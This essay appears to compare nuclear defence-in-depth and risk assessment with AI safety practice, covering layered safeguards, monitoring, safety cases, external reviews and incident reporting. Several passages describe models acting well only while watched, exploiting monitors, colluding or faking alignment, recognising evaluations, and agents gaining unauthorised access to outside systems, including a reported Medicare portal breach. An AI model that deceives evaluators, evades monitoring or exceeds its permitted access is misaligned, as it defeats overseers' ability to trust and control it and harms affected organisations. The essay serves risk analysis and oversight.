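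The objection about adversaries is stronger. Unlike a flood, an attacker looks for the weakest point in the defences. In the SolarWinds attack, which Ee and colleagues cite, hackers linked to Russia got past standard defences by hiding malicious code in a software supplier's updates, and infected 18,000 companies. A low failure rate also offers less protection against someone who can keep trying. If two independent safeguards fail together once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who automates 10,000 attempts will get through about once.

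Nuclear engineers haven't worked out how to make layers of security independent either. Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, finds plenty of guidance on independent levels for preventing accidents but none for stopping intruders. A plant's fences and other physical barriers are not independent layers, because they all detect or delay intruders and depend on someone responding.

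Ee and colleagues' last objection is that operators can return a reactor to a safe state by shutting it down, while an AI system may have no such state. This overstates how safe a shut-down reactor is. The reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically before the tsunami arrived, but their fuel still produced heat and needed cooling. INSAG reported in 1996 that, in some risk assessments, shutdown periods contributed about as much to the frequency of core damage as periods of operation. A developer can stop a model on its own servers almost at once, although doing so may cause harm if hospitals or utilities depend on it.

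The objection is much harder to answer once a developer publishes a model's weights. As Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall the weights, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and the model can run where nobody monitors it. The developer then largely loses control over levels 2 to 4.

AI also raises a difficulty that has no nuclear counterpart. A sufficiently capable model might work against the safety system, which a pump doesn't do even when it fails. For example, the model might behave well only while it is being watched, or exploit a weakness in the system that monitors it.

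### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai tested whether layering works for alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as they intend. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, all ten fail in one case in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails once in a hundred.

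To find out which of these cases is closer to reality, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In one, people rate the model's answers; in another, an AI system rates them; in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three:

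- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- Narrow training, such as on insecure computer code, causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- The model draws the wrong general lesson from its safety training.

The two techniques that use AI systems as raters or supervisors have the same failure modes, including collusion between AI systems. A developer who used all three techniques would have much less protection than three independent techniques would give.

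Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering identifies the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them. In Dung and Mai's analysis, the only condition that clearly makes both fail is the model generalising wrongly from its training. But nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether developers can combine the two. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses overall would probably make a model less capable or more expensive to train, so competing companies have little reason to choose them.

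Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it should carry only moderate weight. They reached their verdicts mainly by argument, without running their own experiments. Some verdicts are also unsettled. For example, they write in the text that iterated amplification may be open to deception and collusion, but list it in the summary table as open to neither. A developer also can't tell how often a condition will defeat two techniques just from knowing that it could.

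The paper deliberately leaves out monitoring and other controls that limit harm from a badly aligned model, so nearly everything it compares belongs to INSAG's level 1, prevention. Its result is a good reason not to count three training methods as three levels of defence, but it doesn't show that training, monitoring and access limits would all fail together.

### Designing and testing the layers

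Defenders of the approach can reply that these objections change how developers should build and test the layers but do not make layering pointless. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, takes this position. It argues that defence in depth is "not simple duplication" and that safeguards should draw on partly independent observations, models and authority. The layers also have to connect, so that an alarm reaches something with the power to act in time.

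For a language model, independent layers of defence could mean using a different model as the monitor, and using ordinary software that doesn't rely on either model to limit what the system can do. But two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text and share blind spots, so a developer has to measure their independence rather than assume it.

A developer can check whether two safeguards fail independently by collecting the attacks that get past the first and trying them on the second. Suppose each safeguard stops 99 per cent of attacks when tested alone, but the second stops only half of those that beat the first. Together they let through one attack in 200, fifty times the one in 10,000 that the developer would expect if the failures were independent.

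The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) describes a more systematic method for reactors. Reviewers go through all five levels and identify what could stop each safety function from working, and by what mechanism. An AI developer could do the same and look for any mechanism that appears at more than one level.

If the layers turn out to be largely independent, testing becomes easier. INSAG observed that a plant with several independent levels needs only moderate reliability from each component, which engineers can confirm from experience. The same is true of AI safeguards. A few hundred trials can show whether a filter fails about once in 100 attempts, but confirming a rate of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands.

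The case for defence in depth is strongest for misuse of a model that the developer runs itself. The developer can see requests, change filters, close accounts and withdraw the model if necessary. Attackers will adapt, so the developer has to keep testing, but it can respond to what it finds.

Once a model's weights are published, improving the layers of defence is not enough, because most of them no longer apply. INSAG faced a similar problem with the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel, where independent levels of defence may not be feasible. It called for extra precautions in materials, inspection and design margins, and it allowed designers to leave a serious event out of their safety case only if they could show convincingly that prevention was very reliable. The equivalent for AI would be to show, before publishing the weights, that the model could not cause severe harm even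 with its safeguards removed.

The reply is least convincing for a model that might act against its own safeguards. A developer can keep the monitor separate and restrict what the model can reach, which probably helps more than another round of similar training because neither measure depends on the model's cooperation. But a single ability might let the model defeat several safeguards at once, and a model that recognises a test may not reveal that ability. Developers would then have to guess what share of failures have a common cause, the most important number in the calculation.

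## Can AI developers meet the engineering principles and risk targets?

Reactor designers, like AI developers, have to estimate how often protections fail together, but they have more evidence to work from. They use familiar parts, assess each design before construction, and study failures at other plants. These habits correspond to three of INSAG's nine general technical principles: proven engineering practices, safety assessment, and learning from operating experience. INSAG's numerical risk targets also depend on all three habits.

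### Proven technology

INSAG expects engineers to write proven technology into codes and standards so that builders can rely on it. A designer can look up how thick a pipe must be for a given pressure because earlier engineers tested similar pipes. This principle depends on new plants resembling earlier ones. In 1992 INSAG expected new plants to be improved versions of the water-cooled reactors already running, and it inferred the new plants' safety from the record of those reactors.

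Anthropic argues similarly in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. A misaligned model has aims its developer did not intend. But Anthropic lists, among the limits of its analysis, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A larger pump may also surprise its designers, but it does not gain abilities that the smaller one lacked.

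AI developers have few codes and standards to consult. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the industry will need shared technical standards but must first publish much more evidence. Competitors struggle to exchange details privately, for legal and social reasons, so they learn mainly from one another's publications, which are often too vague to copy.

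Some other technical principles are easier to apply to AI. For quality assurance, a developer can keep records of its training data, code and tests, and check that staff followed the procedures. For human factors, it can design the work of supervising AI agents so that people notice mistakes, for instance by not asking one person to approve hundreds of actions an hour.

Radiation protection has no direct counterpart in AI. Instruments can measure doses, doses from different sources add up, and specialists know roughly how the risk of cancer rises with dose. AI developers have no common unit for adding the harm from a model's bad medical advice to the harm from its help with a cyberattack.

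### Two ways to assess a design

INSAG calls for a safety assessment before construction and operation begin, with review by independent experts and updates by the operator when important new information appears. Assessing a plant before it is built requires a design that can be analysed in advance. Nobody can reliably calculate from a training plan what the finished AI model will be able to do, so developers carry out most of their assessment after training.

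Deterministic analysis is one of two methods that nuclear assessors use. They take a design basis accident, such as the break of a large coolant pipe, and add pessimistic assumptions, for example that external power fails at the same moment and one emergency pump does not start. They then calculate whether the fuel stays cool enough. If it does not, the designers change the plant, however improbable the accident is.

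Probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) adds the probabilities. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, follow each one through the successes and failures of the safety systems, and multiply. Suppose that a plant loses external power once in ten years, that its emergency generators then fail one time in 100, and that staff fail to restore power in time in one of every 20 such cases. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is:

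0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 per year

That is once in 20,000 years. Analysts do the same for every sequence they can identify and add up the results. They can then estimate releases of radioactive material and health effects, but the estimates become less precise at each step.

INSAG thought probabilistic safety assessment was most valuable for finding weaknesses. At the Zion plant in the United States, analysts found that one type of accident accounted for most of the risk and pushed the estimated frequency of core damage above once in 10,000 years. Modifications were expected to bring the estimate down to 0.6 times in 10,000 years. The finding was useful even if the totals were wrong, because the owner could see what to fix.

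An AI developer could already use something like deterministic analysis. It could specify an attack, assume that one safeguard is not working, and test whether the others stop it. PSA is harder, because the developer needs a reasonably complete list of ways to cause harm and a probability for each step.

### INSAG's targets and the record

INSAG's target for existing plants is less than about one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of a plant's operation, or 10⁻⁴ per plant-year. Large releases that require prompt action off site should be at least ten times rarer than core damage. For future plants, the core damage target is 10⁻⁵ per plant-year. INSAG explained that at this rate, 1,000 such plants would have an accident like Three Mile Island about once a century.

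In 1992 INSAG checked the target for existing plants against experience. Water-cooled reactors had run for about 5,000 reactor-years and suffered one severe accident, at Three Mile Island. Chernobyl did not count because it was a different type of reactor. INSAG rejected the argument that Three Mile Island should also be excluded because its operators had not met modern standards. Until the accident, people had generally assumed that the plant was being run safely.

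One accident in 5,000 reactor-years is twice the target rate, but INSAG considered it statistically consistent with the target. The formula in INSAG's *Potential Exposure in Nuclear Safety* (1995) supports this. If accidents happen with a constant average frequency *f* and are independent, the probability of at least one in a period *t* is:

1 − e^(−*ft*)

With *f* at 10⁻⁴ and *t* at 5,000, the probability is 39 per cent, so one accident would not be surprising even if plants met the target exactly. The record is also consistent with many other frequencies. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one accident in 200,000 reactor-years to one in 900.

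The same formula gives the amount of experience that would settle the matter. The probability of no accidents at all is e^(−*ft*). To support a claim that the frequency is below *f* with 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be no more than 5 per cent:

e^(−*ft*) = 0.05, so *ft* = ln 20 ≈ 3

Under the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that reactors meet a target of 10⁻⁴ severe accidents per reactor-year requires about 30,000 reactor-years without one. A target of 10⁻⁵ requires about 300,000. If the record includes one accident, the requirement for the 10⁻⁴ target rises to about 47,000.

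INSAG admitted that the record was "far too short" to test its target for releases. PSA was somewhat more helpful. In the most thorough study available, covering five American plants, all five met the target for core damage and four met a stricter version of the target for releases. The fifth missed it by a factor of two, well within the margin of error. INSAG found these results only modestly reassuring. Estimates for several plants elsewhere were about ten times worse than the core damage target. INSAG accepted that these estimates might be wrong but wanted the plants improved anyway.

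### What would an AI developer count?

Reactors only roughly meet the two conditions behind the formula, independence and a constant frequency. The three cases of core damage at Fukushima, for example, were hardly independent. The frequency has also changed. A researcher at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that the yearly probability of core damage at a plant was around one in 1,000 before the Three Mile Island accident, and between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 after operators had acted on its lessons.

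AI has no obvious equivalent of the reactor-year. A developer could count requests, but most are harmless, and a service that handled a billion requests a day would still fail about once a day at a failure rate of one in a billion. A developer could instead count years of a model's use, but a thousand copies share the same flaws, so they do not provide a thousand independent records. Years of a developer's operation might suit a catastrophic risk best, but even 20 developers would need 1,500 years to accumulate 30,000.

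Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much an incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought its Claude models might have had internet access. It found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. After discovering a fourth case, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. The first count gives one incident in 47,000 transcripts and the second gives one in 120 million. Neither is a usable accident rate, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to gain such access, and all four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet.

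Even with a good unit, the frequency would not stay constant, because developers replace models within months and connect them to new tools, while attackers learn what works. A clean record for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor. INSAG wrote in 1995 that any statement of probability depends on a statistical model of the situation. If the situation changes, the old estimate may no longer apply.

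### Risk thresholds and safety cases

Two papers in 2024 nevertheless argued for setting limits on AI risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compared two kinds of limit. A capability threshold, like those in Anthropic's policy, describes something a model can do. A risk threshold states how much risk is too much, for example by limiting how far a model may raise the probability of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. They found risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on capabilities.

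In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer, Krueger and colleagues proposed putting the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that they were keeping risks below limits set by a regulator. The developers' evidence would cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security and safety culture. This is close to what INSAG expects of a plant operator.

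Other researchers have since tried to supply the numbers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues adapted PSA directly in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors trace the paths from a model's abilities to harm to society, place each path's likelihood and severity in broad bands, and write down their assumptions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, starts with the damage attackers would cause without AI. Experts then judge how much a model with given benchmark scores would help at each step of an attack.

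Such models can show which step contributes most to the risk, which was also the main benefit of PSA at Zion. Their total risk estimates are less trustworthy because many of the inputs are expert judgements. INSAG accepted expert judgement as a source of probabilities but warned that it could give very different results from observed frequencies.

More fundamentally, specialists in software reliability doubt that it makes sense to give software failures a probability, because these failures are systematic. Littlewood and Strigini answered part of this objection in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), arguing that a failure rate is still meaningful because nobody knows when an input that triggers a flaw will arrive. But they concluded that testing could not support claims of extremely low failure rates, because it would take far too long. Their defence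 of probability also works less well for a public AI model, because attackers choose their inputs and keep changing them.

Developers can use safety cases to argue that a system is safe without reducing everything to one number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) credits the British nuclear industry with formally introducing them in 1965. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers have sketched examples, such as an argument that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

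Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. They point to aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and the tests before release are one step among many. Safety cases for AI concentrate on release and tend to argue that a model is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. A fuller case would start before training and cover the model until its retirement. In it, the developer might explain why they chose a design with human-readable reasoning over a more capable design without it.

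A safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision the company has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases on similar grounds and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. They are right about the nuclear tradition, but it is less certain that companies would write such cases under commercial pressure. That depends largely on who reviews them.

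### Independent review in practice

Anthropic's August report is a useful test because outsiders have examined it. Its argument about misalignment has some of the structure of a PSA. Anthropic considers whether its models have dangerous abilities it has missed, whether they have hidden misalignment, and whether its safeguards would prevent the resulting harm. It rates the answers in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which avoids false precision, but the ratings would have to be converted into numbers before anyone could multiply them.

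In October, three METR researchers reviewed this argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An argument based on limited capabilities will also be weaker for the next model if that model is more capable.

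The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A capability threshold is of limited use if the developer and its reviewer cannot agree whether a model has crossed it, whereas severe core damage in a reactor is easier to recognise, at least afterwards.

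Better access did not make all the evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing the material might add to the risk under review. But outside scientists then have to trust METR's judgement, which Cotra hoped to avoid.

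The reviews also came late by INSAG's standard. METR published them in October and November, but they covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. By 12 November, Anthropic had already issued the safety documentation for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Still, the industry is getting used to outside assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let the group assess misalignment risks from the AI agents they use internally.

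### Models that recognise tests

In principle, AI developers have a great advantage over nuclear engineers because they can run 30,000 tests in much less time than it takes to accumulate 30,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure would support the claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, provided that the model behaves in use as it does in the tests.

That condition is in doubt. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

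The figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to showing this. Its investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test, and an AI judge scored whether those signs were connected to a particular choice. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the judge found such a connection in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic could investigate this by suppressing the internal signs of test awareness and running the same scenarios again. Until developers know the size of the effect, more tests of the same kind will add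 little confidence.

### Learning from incidents

INSAG expects operators to report and analyse unusual events and pass the lessons on, even when nobody was hurt. Three Mile Island shows why. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The plant was running at low power and escaped serious damage. Eighteen months later, a similar valve failure and a similar mistake caused the accident at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on the accident found that nobody had by then given other utilities clear instructions based on the Davis-Besse event.

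Nuclear engineers call an event like the one at Davis-Besse a precursor, meaning a fault or mistake that could have caused a severe accident if other defences had not compensated for it. Precursors are much more common than severe accidents, so they can reveal a trend long before anyone has 30,000 reactor-years of data. They may be the most useful events for AI developers to count.

Some organisations have begun to learn from such events. Anthropic's first scan missed the fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found only in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search and notified everyone affected. After AISI's own test agents acted against real people, the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made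 before resuming most of its evaluations, including tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring. Publishing these changes lets other testers fix the same weakness before it causes an incident of their own, a warning that the operators at Three Mile Island did not get.

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Publishing incidents months later can still help other developers, but it is too late for an affected organisation that needs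 to secure its systems. AI incidents have no treaty comparable to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986), which governments adopted after Chernobyl and which requires a state to tell others promptly about a release that might affect them.

The published cases do not yet amount to a precursor record like the one for American reactors. A developer with 19 published incidents may have less safe agents than a developer with none, or it may have looked harder. Companies would have to agree on what counts as an incident, and report how much their agents were used and in what conditions, before anyone could tell which is true.
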